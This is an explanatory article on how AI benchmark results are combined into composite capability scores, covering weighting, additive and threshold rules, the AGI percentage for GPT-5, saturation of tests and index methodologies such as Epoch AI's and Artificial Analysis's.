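# Combining AI capability scores into a single number

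## What a composite capability score is

A composite capability score is a single number that summarises how well an AI system performs across several areas, such as mathematics, coding, memory and vision. Developers and outside researchers test AI systems on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme), and a prominent system may have results on dozens of them. A composite score combines those results into one figure that people can compare between systems or track over time. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up the scores of OpenAI's model GPT-5 in ten areas and puts it at 57% of artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult.

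Governments and international bodies were using composite scores to rank countries on competitiveness, innovation or sustainability long before today's AI systems existed. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building such rankings, defines a composite indicator as a set of individual indicators compiled into one index "on the basis of an underlying model". The choice of model matters because the same results can yield quite different numbers under different assumptions about how the areas relate. The OECD also describes a long-running disagreement over whether to combine indicators at all. Aggregators believe a single number can capture something real and attracts attention that a table of figures would not. Non-aggregators would stop at the table because they consider the weighting arbitrary.

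### From test results to one number

A component score is a system's result in one area. A system's profile is the full list of its component scores. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns a profile into a composite score, or into a verdict such as pass or fail.

The OECD sets out ten steps for building a composite, including filling in missing data and checking how much the result depends on the builder's own decisions. For AI capabilities, the main steps are to choose the areas, test the system in each, put the results on a common scale, weight them, combine them and, if someone needs a verdict, set a threshold. Each step involves a choice, such as which areas to include. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch because they want to measure a mind and not its sensors and limbs, but a robotics company would probably include them.

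Test results often come in different units, such as a percentage of correct answers in one area and a completion time in another. Normalisation puts them on a common scale. One widely used method, min-max normalisation, subtracts the lowest result in the comparison from each result and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest, so the weakest system gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. For multiple-choice tests, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead sets zero at the score expected from random guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average, so a raw score of 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes 50%.

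Putting two scores on the same scale does not guarantee that equal gains mean equal improvements. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that a legal score and a quantitative score may both run from zero to one, yet a gain of 0.05 may not be the same improvement in each.

The weights then set how much each area contributes. The OECD regards all weights as value judgements, including equal ones. A builder who gives every area the same weight has decided that they are all worth the same. Equal weights at one level can also produce unequal weights at another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, applies min-max normalisation to every benchmark and sorts the benchmarks into a general and a domain-specific group. Each group gets half of the total weight, split equally among its benchmarks.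 If the general group had ten benchmarks and the domain-specific group had five, each domain-specific benchmark would count twice as much as a general one, even if nobody thought it was twice as important.

### Adding, saturating and counting passes

Two hypothetical models, Even and Uneven, show how much a composite score depends on how its components are combined. Both are scored from 0 to 100 in the same four areas. Even scores 60 in all four, while Uneven scores 100, 100, 40 and 0.

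An additive score is a weighted sum of the component scores. For component scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, it is

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With equal weights this is the ordinary average, and both models get 60 because Uneven's two perfect scores make up for its zero. This is called compensation. In an additive score it is complete, meaning that with equal weights a point gained in any area cancels a point lost in any other, however badly the system already does there. The OECD gives a similar example in which one country has the values 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four social and economic indicators and another has 6 on all four. Their totals are equal, although life in the two countries would be very different. A geometric mean, which here multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root, gives 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

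Compensation, in which a high score offsets a low one, is sometimes acceptable. Reynolds accepts it in an index that only describes, but rejects it where the use has a bottleneck or a red line. For example, an AI assistant's high score in mathematics doesn't help a lawyer when the assistant cites a case that cannot be found.

A saturating score passes each component score through a function f that flattens out, and only then adds:

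S = w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … + wₙf(xₙ)

The simplest such function is a cap, a level above which further ability adds nothing to the score. With a cap at 80, Uneven's profile becomes 80, 80, 40 and 0, and its average falls to 50. Even never reaches the cap, so its average stays at 60. A gentler option is a curve of diminishing returns, on which each further point adds less than the one before. The OECD's running example, a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement, uses logarithms for telephones and electricity, on the grounds that they matter at the earlier stages of technological advance but not at the most advanced. A square-root curve (f(x) = 10√x, which leaves 0 and 100 unchanged) gives Even an average of 77 and Uneven 66. With either method, strong areas can still compensate for weak ones, but extra strength in an already strong area compensates less, and above a cap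 it doesn't compensate at all.

A threshold-based score turns each component score into a pass or a fail. The builder sets a threshold tᵢ for each area and a number k of passes that the system needs:

pass overall if xᵢ ≥ tᵢ in at least k of the n areas

When k equals n, the system must pass in every area, and the rule is called an all-of rule. When k is 1, a single pass is enough, and the rule is called an any-of rule. Anything in between is a k-of-n rule. *Standard Setting* (Kaftandjieva, 2004), a Council of Europe guide to language examinations, uses the older names "conjunctive" for all-of and "disjunctive" for any-of. Its example of an all-of rule is the driving licence, which requires both knowledge of the law and driving skill, so excelling at one does not make up for failing the other. It also describes a mixed rule, which requires a minimum in some areas and lets the others compensate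 for one another.

Even passes the rule "at least 50 in three of four areas", and Uneven fails it because only two of its scores reach 50. Under the rule "at least 90 in any area", the results are reversed. Pass-or-fail rules ignore how far a score is from the threshold, so 51 and 99 count the same against a threshold of 50. The minimum of a profile, 60 for Even and 0 for Uneven, is closely related to the all-of rule but keeps some of this information. It is the highest single threshold that the system could pass in every area.

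| Rule | Even (60, 60, 60, 60) | Uneven (100, 100, 40, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 60 |
| Average with a cap at 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Average after a square-root curve | 77 | 66 |
| Minimum | 60 | 0 |
| At least 50 in three of four areas | pass | fail |
| At least 90 in any area | fail | pass |

A threshold can also apply to the composite score instead of the components. Both models would pass a rule requiring an average of at least 60, because Uneven's high scores offset its zero in the average.

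The rules in the table can rank the two models differently because neither model dominates the other. One model dominates another when it scores at least as high in every area and higher in at least one. If Uneven had scored 100, 100, 60 and 60, it would dominate Even, and none of these rules would rank it below Even.

### Progress, generality and regulation

Which rule suits depends on what somebody wants to know, and people put at least three questions to composite scores.

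Builders of capability indices want to measure how far AI systems have progressed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, is meant to keep models comparable over periods in which they would reach the maximum score on any single benchmark. A low cap on the index would defeat that purpose, because the score would saturate, meaning it would stop rising while the underlying ability still grew.

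AGI percentages, such as the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, are meant to measure how general a system is. For that purpose, Uneven's zero should count heavily against it, and its second perfect score should add little.

Regulators, and the people who supply them with evidence, want to know whether a system needs special rules. For this purpose capability may count against a model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which concerns evidence under the Code of Practice of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, includes this formula:

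score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score, c is its capability score on an outside index (itself a composite), and w is a weight that the user sets. The result falls into one of several grading bands. With w at 0.5 and a safety score of 80, a rise in capability from 50 to 70 lowers the result from 63 to 49. A regulator who fears one dangerous skill in particular may prefer an any-of rule, which would flag Uneven but not Even.

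Doing well on one of these questions does not qualify an index for the others. Reynolds distinguishes four roles for a score, each with its own burden of proof. A description of test results needs sound sampling, marking and arithmetic. A measure of a capability needs evidence that the tests draw on that capability. A predictor has to succeed on cases that weren't used to build it, and an input to a decision also needs a defensible link to the consequences of deciding either way. A good chart of progress would therefore need much more support before it could be written into a statute.

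### What an average already assumes

Most component scores are themselves averages over the questions in a benchmark, so the problem of how to combine results arises before anyone builds a composite. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who reads such an average as a measure of capability has adopted a theory of what capability is, usually without saying so.

The theory behind the plain average is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and was made for people. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

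φ = θ + ε

The error averages to zero and is uncorrelated with ability. In practice, the tester divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions, which treats every question as equally informative.

Item response theory drops that assumption. It posits a latent ability, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that statisticians estimate from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form with one ability θ, the chance of a correct answer is

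P(correct) = σ(aθ − b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, b stands for the difficulty of the question and a for its discrimination, that is, how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose a test has two questions with high discrimination and two with low, and two models each answer two of the four correctly. Both have an accuracy of 50%. The model that got the high-discrimination pair right still receives the higher estimate of ability.

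Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills. Solving 3 + 4 − 1 takes addition and subtraction, so such a model may require both skills for a correct answer (an AND gate). If a question can be solved in several ways, the model may require only one of the skills (an OR gate). These are the same all-of and any-of rules, applied to a single question.

Jo and Wilson tried several such theories on the same data, from seven open-source language models and eight tasks, with the questions reworded in various ways. Averages and latent abilities mostly ranked the models alike, but one model was equally accurate on two tasks and had a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. The estimates also depended on the choice of skills. Estimated social reasoning rose markedly when the analysis included world knowledge as a separate skill, which could then account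 for some of the failures on film recommendations and causal judgements. The study is small, but it suggests that averages may work nearly as well for ranking models. Claims about how much of an ability a model has are less well supported.

All of these theories treat mistakes as noise, which fits AI systems poorly. Rewording or reformatting a question can shift a language model's results, and adding more questions in the same style will not average out the shift. Jo and Wilson therefore want evaluators to fill in an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score should mean, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the test covers, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory.

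Jo and Wilson consider two objections. Some engineers see benchmarks as tools for quick iteration, so they accept a crude average if it tracks later performance. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but reply that engineers still decide which variation to ignore, and that this decision causes trouble when the score is used outside its original setting. Others care only whether a score predicts what happens in use, such as failures or user satisfaction. Jo and Wilson largely agree, but keep the explicit theory to help work out what the score is predicting.

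## Adding scores up: the AGI percentage

The 57% for GPT-5 is about as simple as an additive score gets. Hendrycks and colleagues published it in October 2025, in a paper they revised that December. They thought debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI) were getting nowhere because the term had no fixed meaning, so people could demand more whenever an AI system met their standard. Earlier in 2025, in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the machine learning engineer Arseny Moskvichev also complained that nobody can plan how to reach such a vague goal, or tell for certain when a system has reached it.

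Hendrycks and colleagues list human abilities, assign points to each, and add up the points a system earns to get a score out of 100. A system that earns every point counts as an AGI.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence. It grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and many narrow abilities, such as remembering a short sequence, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time have moved towards this model since the late 1990s.

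Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten broad abilities 10% of the total score each, then divided each 10% among narrower abilities. The table shows this division and the results for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), all in percentage points of the total score.

| Ability (10 points each) | How the points divide | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
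| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, vision 4, across senses 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, meaning 3, verbatim recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
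| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some accounts put GPT-5 at 58%. That figure comes from the earlier version of the paper and still appears in the discussion section of the revised version, but the ten entries in the table add up to 57%.

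A full score is beyond a typical graduate. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Full marks in algebra require solving competition problems. Full marks in induction require scoring in the top tenth of the population on Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Someone at the 75th percentile would get two of the four points. On the speed tasks, however, a system only has to match the average well-educated adult.

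Psychology supports the list of abilities better than it supports the way their scores are added up. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way of judging claims about AGI, treats the list as a protection against cherry-picking. Psychologists settled the structure in advance, so a developer can't drop the areas in which its system does badly without openly revising the definition. But the paper distinguishes the independent origin of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from the later choices about how to adapt the tests for AI, weight them and certify a result. Giving each ability a weight of 10% is one of those later choices and doesn't come from the theory.

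### How a grader awards the points

Anyone who wants an AGI score has to check whether a system can do a large collection of tasks, using the best tests available at the time. No automatic test produces the score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples. They prefer this approach to a fixed set of questions because such sets tend to cover an ability poorly, and developers sometimes train their models on very similar questions.

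For some tasks the paper names a benchmark and a pass mark. A model earns both arithmetic points if it scores more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, as long as it hasn't memorised the answers and still does well when the tester varies the questions. Other tasks use human examinations, such as American Advanced Placement chemistry, where the top grade earns a science point. For long-term memory storage, the tester shows the system a story, a set of faces or a phone number, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the material in a new session with external tools switched off.

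Elsewhere the grader has to use judgement. In the voice tasks, the grader decides whether the system's speech sounds natural or robotic. In one image task, the system has to show Abraham Lincoln touching his toes, barefoot, while George Washington does chin-ups in boots, and the grader decides whether the image is good enough. In auditory processing, only the four points for speech recognition have a numerical pass mark, and in long-term memory storage, only one of the ten points does. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that "different people could issue their own estimates of the AGI score" and leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable. The totals are published without a margin of error, so a gap of one or two points between systems probably means very little.

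The total is a sum of points, most of which come from pass-or-fail rules. In science, a model gets one point for proficiency in one of three subjects and two points for proficiency in two or all three. In visual perception, it gets two points for proficiency at one of five tasks and four for proficiency at all five, with no extra credit for two, three or four tasks. In visual reasoning, it gets two points only if it passes 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills from mental rotation to reading clocks.

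GPT-5 could therefore have passed four of those five benchmarks and still scored zero for visual reasoning. These rules can also make the total jump. All four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false answers) depend on an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without web search. A model would gain nothing by cutting its error rate from 50% to 6%, but would gain all four points by cutting it from 6% to 4%. Those four points would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%.

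### The case for a plain sum

Hendrycks and colleagues' remarks amount to an argument for adding scores, though they don't set it out formally. The argument is that general intelligence requires breadth, that no ability should get extra weight because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI system, and that anyone can check a sum.

Equal shares reward breadth up to a point, because a system can earn at most 10 points for mathematics and has to earn the other 90 elsewhere. But this is a reason for having a long list with a limit on each item, which could be combined with almost any formula. A plain sum also gives Even and Uneven the same score, although Even is surely broader. Someone who cared mainly about breadth would want a formula that separates them, such as the coherence score in Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

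In people, reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, which might be a reason to count reasoning more heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this correlation need not hold for AI systems, so they take no position on which broad abilities matter and give each an equal weight of 10%.

Agnosticism is a fair starting point, but it doesn't settle the weights, because they also depend on where the builder draws the lines between abilities. The list has separate entries for storing and retrieving memories, which together get 20%. It has only one for speed, although the paper relates speed to three broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: processing speed, reaction speed and, to a lesser extent, the speed of physical movement. An equally agnostic builder could merge the two memory abilities and average their scores. With nine equally weighted abilities,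 GPT-5 would rise from 57% to 61% and GPT-4 from 27% to 28%. A builder who thought lasting memory essential could give storage 30% and split the rest equally, which would put GPT-5 at 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one of many possible configurations and that more discretionary ones could be reasonable.

Within working memory, vision gets twice the weight of text or sound, partly because the reading and auditory tasks already test some memory for words and sounds. This sensibly corrects for double counting, but it means the weights below the top level depend on judgements about how the tests overlap.

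Transparency is the best of the three reasons. Anyone can trace each of GPT-5's 57 points to a row in a table and see how a different grading decision would change the total. Many developers publish much less detail. In Science News, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo criticised them for giving a single accuracy figure per benchmark, with no breakdown of which types of question a model got right. The AGI score isn't fully open, though. The four points for induction depend on two private sets of Raven's matrices, so an outsider can't repeat that part exactly. Readers also need the table, because they can't recover the profile of scores from the 57% total alone.

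Of these reasons, only ease of checking favours adding in particular, because breadth and agnosticism would support a geometric mean or a minimum just as well. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe the total as a figure they provide for convenience.

### What addition assumes

Complete compensation means that points lost on one ability can be made up with points from another, at a fixed rate. On the AGI score, natural-sounding speech and deduction earn two points each. Transcribing speech as accurately as a human, in quiet and in noise, earns four points, as does keeping hallucinations below the limit.

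The same total can therefore describe very different systems. GPT-5's scores, as percentages of the maximum in each area and in the order of the table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. An imaginary model that scored 57 in every area would have the same average. It would be worse than GPT-5 at mathematics, reading and writing, but it would pass more than half of the memory-storage tasks, where GPT-5 passes none. The two models differ in the same way as Even and Uneven, and a user who needs a calculation checked would choose a different one from a user who needs an assistant for a six-month project.

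Adding scores also assumes that the value of one ability does not depend on the level of another. Decision theorists call the precise condition preferential independence. It holds if, when two systems differ in some areas and are equal in all the others, the choice between them stays the same whatever level they share in those other areas.

It plausibly fails for knowledge, reasoning and memory. Suppose system A scores 90 in general knowledge and 60 in reasoning, system B scores 60 and 90, and the two score the same on everything else. If neither can store anything new, A may be the better choice, because B will never fill the gaps in what it knows. If both have excellent long-term storage, B may be better, because it can learn the missing facts and still reason well. The choice between A and B then depends on their level of memory, even though that level is the same for both.

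No additive score can reproduce that flip. Write the value of a system as a sum of separate terms, one for each area:

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Both systems have the same score for memory storage, so it cancels when we compare their sums. Changing that shared score therefore can't change which system comes out ahead. On the AGI score, A and B tie whether memory is poor or excellent.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, when at least three areas matter and the preferences are consistent and continuous, a ranking can take the form of such a sum if and only if every group of areas is preferentially independent of the rest. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) made this condition a standard check for anyone who wants to add scores together. Passing the check would not justify the AGI score's formula, because the terms in the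 sum need not rise in a straight line with the scores. A geometric mean also passes if every score is above zero, since its logarithm is a sum. Using the plain average means also assuming that each further point within an area is worth as much as the one before, and that points in different areas are worth the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt the assumption. They call the ten abilities "deeply interdependent" and note that advanced mathematics also takes reasoning, and that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest components. If so, a sum is an odd choice, because improving the engine's strong parts adds little power while a weak part limits it.

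They also warn that the total could mislead. A system with full marks in nine areas and nothing in long-term memory storage would score 90%, but its "amnesia" would leave it functionally impaired, because it would have to relearn the context in every interaction. They therefore recommend publishing a system's cognitive profile alongside its AGI score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same point in arguing against equal weights. A system with 90% in speed and none in memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Whether long prompts and search tools can make up for the missing memory is a separate dispute, more relevant to averages that penalise weak areas.

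A defender of the sum could answer that the AGI score is meant to measure how much of a list of human abilities a system covers, not how useful or powerful the system is. Counting points on a list doesn't require a theory of how the abilities work together. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the score means. GPT-5's 57% would mean only that it earned 57 of the 100 points on the list, not that it has 57% of a human's general intelligence or can do 57% of what a person can do.

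### Why 57% is not a distance

The same systems score 100% whether the formula is the average, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean or the minimum. No area can score above 100, so each formula gives 100 only when all ten areas score 100. If AGI means 100%, a system must therefore score 100 in every area to qualify.

The two formulas would give different scores to every system that falls short of AGI. GPT-5 scores 57% by the average and 0% by the minimum, yet it has the same things left to learn under either formula. Because the percentage depends so heavily on the choice of formula, it can't measure how far a model has progressed towards AGI.

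The AGI score is also a poor guide to how long the remaining progress will take. It rose by 30 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, and at that rate the missing 43 points would take about three more years. But the gains were uneven: seven points came from reasoning, six each from mathematics and auditory processing, four each from vision and from reading and writing, two from working memory and one from general knowledge. GPT-5 already has the full score in mathematics, so that area can't add any more. Long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. The three-year estimate therefore assumes steady progress in areas that had shown none. Progress there might come in one jump, if somebody finds a good method for lasting memory, or it might take much longer.

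Some points also take more effort to earn than others. One point of the total is for spelling tasks such as counting the letters in a word, and another is for watching a video of up to three hours and answering questions about it. Hendrycks and colleagues list hallucinations and continual learning (taking in new information after training) among the remaining grand challenges. When they wrote the paper, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. They based that forecast on the particular barriers, not on the size of the gap between 57 and 100.

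The percentage also does not measure economic effects, so a score of 57% does not mean that AI can do 57% of human jobs. The list covers core cognitive abilities and leaves out specialised professional know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation. They distinguish AGI from what they call "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. They also reject profit as a criterion, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

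### Objections to the definition itself

Some critics doubt that any combination of the ten area scores captures general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that breadth here means covering many areas, which is different from transferring a skill to new conditions. It also points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to pursue goals independently, but doesn't state whether performing well in response to prompts is enough. Two people could therefore accept the same 100% score and still disagree about whether the system can run a project unsupervised.

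Reynolds considers the ten areas a major improvement on narrow leaderboards, but objects that graders test each system only once. For an ability like memory, a single result may not show whether the system keeps what it has learned.

Hendrycks and colleagues use human tests on machines, and they admit that the comparison is awkward for image generation, which an AI system does by direct computation and a person does through mental imagery or with tools. They keep the task because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images an important part of intelligence today. Their examples are in English, and the cultural ones lean towards the United States, so a well-educated adult from another country could lose points for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

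Before the AGI score existed, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that he didn't think it mattered whether AI models were generally intelligent, because attempts to measure general ability don't necessarily clarify what the models are good for. Publishing the profile partly addresses this objection, because users can look up the relevant area, which they can't do with the total alone.

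### Newer models

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and much stronger models have come out since. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

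The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had already proposed. One is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

A result like this would barely change the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues relate ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, which they test with a card-sorting task from psychology and which is worth one point. They relate the ARC-AGI challenge more generally to induction, which is worth four points. GPT-5 already had two of those five points, so full marks on both abilities would have raised its score from 57% to 60%. Further progress in mathematics would have added nothing, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for it.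 To estimate a score for Astra, a grader would need results on the abilities where GPT-5 lost most of its points, above all whether the model can remember what someone told it two days earlier.

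## How composite scores saturate

A composite score can stop rising while the abilities behind it still grow. This saturation has three common causes.

A test may have too few hard questions, so that a model answers nearly everything correctly and the tester can't detect further improvement. The builder of a composite may deliberately cap the credit, often at human level, as the AGI score does. The formula may also have diminishing returns, like the square-root curve that gave Even 77 and Uneven 66. On that curve, going from 0 to 1 in an area adds ten points, while going from 99 to 100 adds half a point.

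A composite score can stop separating strong models because its formula caps or flattens high scores, or because a test is too easy. Anyone who has the component scores can undo a cap or curve by combining them with another formula. An easy test needs harder questions, because no formula can recover how far apart two models are if both get 99%. The AGI score has both problems with the arithmetic test GSM8K, since its 95% pass mark discards all differences above that line and the test has only five percentage points left there.

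### The S-shaped curve

As ability grows, the score on a test usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while most questions are too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again once most questions are easy. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fits a standard version of this curve to 4,605 benchmark scores in order to measure how fast AI services are getting cheaper at a given level of capability. Without its error term, the curve is

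log(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d)

where s is the score as a proportion, θ the model's ability, d the difficulty of the test and a its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope of the curve, which is the change in score for a small change in ability, is

ds/dθ = a · s(1 − s)

The product s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.029 at 97%, so the same small gain in ability moves the higher score about one ninth as much. With a = 1, a gain of 0.1 in ability raises a score of 50% to 52.5%, but a score of 97% only to 97.3%.

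Steady progress can therefore look like a slowdown. Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit a year, again with a = 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Gain in points | – | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The curve is equally flat at the bottom, so a small improvement in capability changes a score of 3% as little as it changes a score of 97%. A test that is far too hard for today's models therefore shows small improvements no better than one that is far too easy.

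Saturation also changes how much each test matters in a composite. Suppose a composite averages two tests with equal weights and equal discrimination, and a model scores 97% on one and 50% on the other. If the model's ability on both rises slightly by the same amount, about 90% of the increase in the average comes from the second test, even though the weights are equal.

Adding more questions of the same difficulty helps, but near the ceiling it takes many of them. Random error shrinks there, but the slope shrinks faster. If each question is an independent trial on this curve, a tester needs almost nine times as many questions at 97% as at 50% to estimate ability with the same precision.

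Perfect scores are a bigger problem, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability. Zhu therefore moves scores of exactly 0 or 1 inward by 0.001 before fitting the curve. With a = 1, a perfect score then counts as 6.9 units of ability above the test's difficulty. An adjustment of 0.01 would have made it 4.6, and we can't tell from the data which adjustment is right.

### Where the AGI score can still rise

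A composite's headroom is the number of points a system could still gain. In an additive score, each area's headroom is its weight multiplied by the share of marks still missing. GPT-5 has 43 points of headroom: 10 in long-term memory storage, 7 in speed, 6 each in working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 4 in auditory processing, 3 in reasoning and 1 in general knowledge.

About half of the points still to be gained are in the three kinds of memory. Further progress in mathematics or writing would not raise the score. Perfecting general knowledge and reasoning would raise it only to 61%.

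Whether this cap is a flaw depends on the purpose of the score. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the abilities that well-educated people frequently have, and they explicitly do not want to measure "a superhuman aggregate" of everybody's knowledge and skills. The cap suits that purpose. If superhuman mathematics could earn 40 points instead of 10, GPT-5 with that ability would score 87% even though it still couldn't remember anything from one session to the next.

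The same cap is a serious flaw for someone tracking AI progress. Hendrycks and colleagues write that current systems are "far smarter on some specific tasks" than well-educated people, but the total leaves that out. A system that just matched a highly proficient person in every area would score 100%, and so would one that far surpassed everyone.

Diminishing returns are harder to justify than a cap because they depend on the claim that each extra point is worth less than the one before. That is plausible for the OECD's examples, telephones and electricity, but the opposite can be true for AI systems that carry out long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 97% of the time, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole task without an error 22% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 61% of the time. This two-point gain matters a great deal to a user, but a formula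 that discounts gains near the top would give it almost no weight.

### How fast a hard test expires

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take an expert days to solve. In July 2025, the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3%, and most other leading models scored 0% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*).

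Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

Epoch AI, which publishes FrontierMath, updated the benchmark on 12 June 2026 to address errors in 42% of its problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50.

Faulty questions lower the real ceiling of a test, because a model that works out the right answer doesn't get the mark. If a share e of the questions has this defect, the highest score that a model can earn through correct answers is

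maximum score = 1 − e

If all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the original set would have been 62%. A model at 60% would have been close to that ceiling, even though its score suggested plenty of room to improve. Some of the errors may have been less damaging, so 62% is the lowest the ceiling could have been.

The corrections don't explain most of Astra's lead over 2025 models. Even in the worst case, a model that solved nearly all of the sound problems would have scored about 60% on the original set, roughly ten times the best score from July 2025.

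A more awkward problem is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the withheld ones, so privileged access doesn't seem to explain its results. The same comparison for Astra would show whether its score deserves equal trust.

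With so few problems, an error in grading just one changes a model's score by about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a defect in the automatic grader, discovered in January 2026, had denied GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 credit for one problem. The larger correction in June raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore obscured how close the models were to the ceiling more than which model was best.

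### Replacing the tests

The obvious remedy is to replace saturated tests with harder ones. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, does this regularly for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
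|---|---|
| Knowledge work | long office projects (AA-Briefcase) 15%, workflows in business software (AutomationBench-AA) 5%, questions about long documents (GDP.pdf) 5% |
| Coding | changes to open-source projects (FrontierCode 2.0) 15%, tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) 10% |
| Science | scientific work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench-Science) 15%, physics research problems (CritPt v2) 10% |
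| General | factual accuracy and avoiding hallucinations (AA-Omniscience) 15%, difficult academic questions (HLE-Diamond) 10% |

Most of these tests produce percentages, which can't exceed 100. AA-Briefcase instead produces an Elo rating, which is based on comparisons between pairs of models and has no upper limit. To fit this rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so gains above a rating of 2,500 don't raise the index. Below that cap, a lead of 90 rating points adds about 0.7 points to the index. Artificial Analysis says it may change these limits as models improve.

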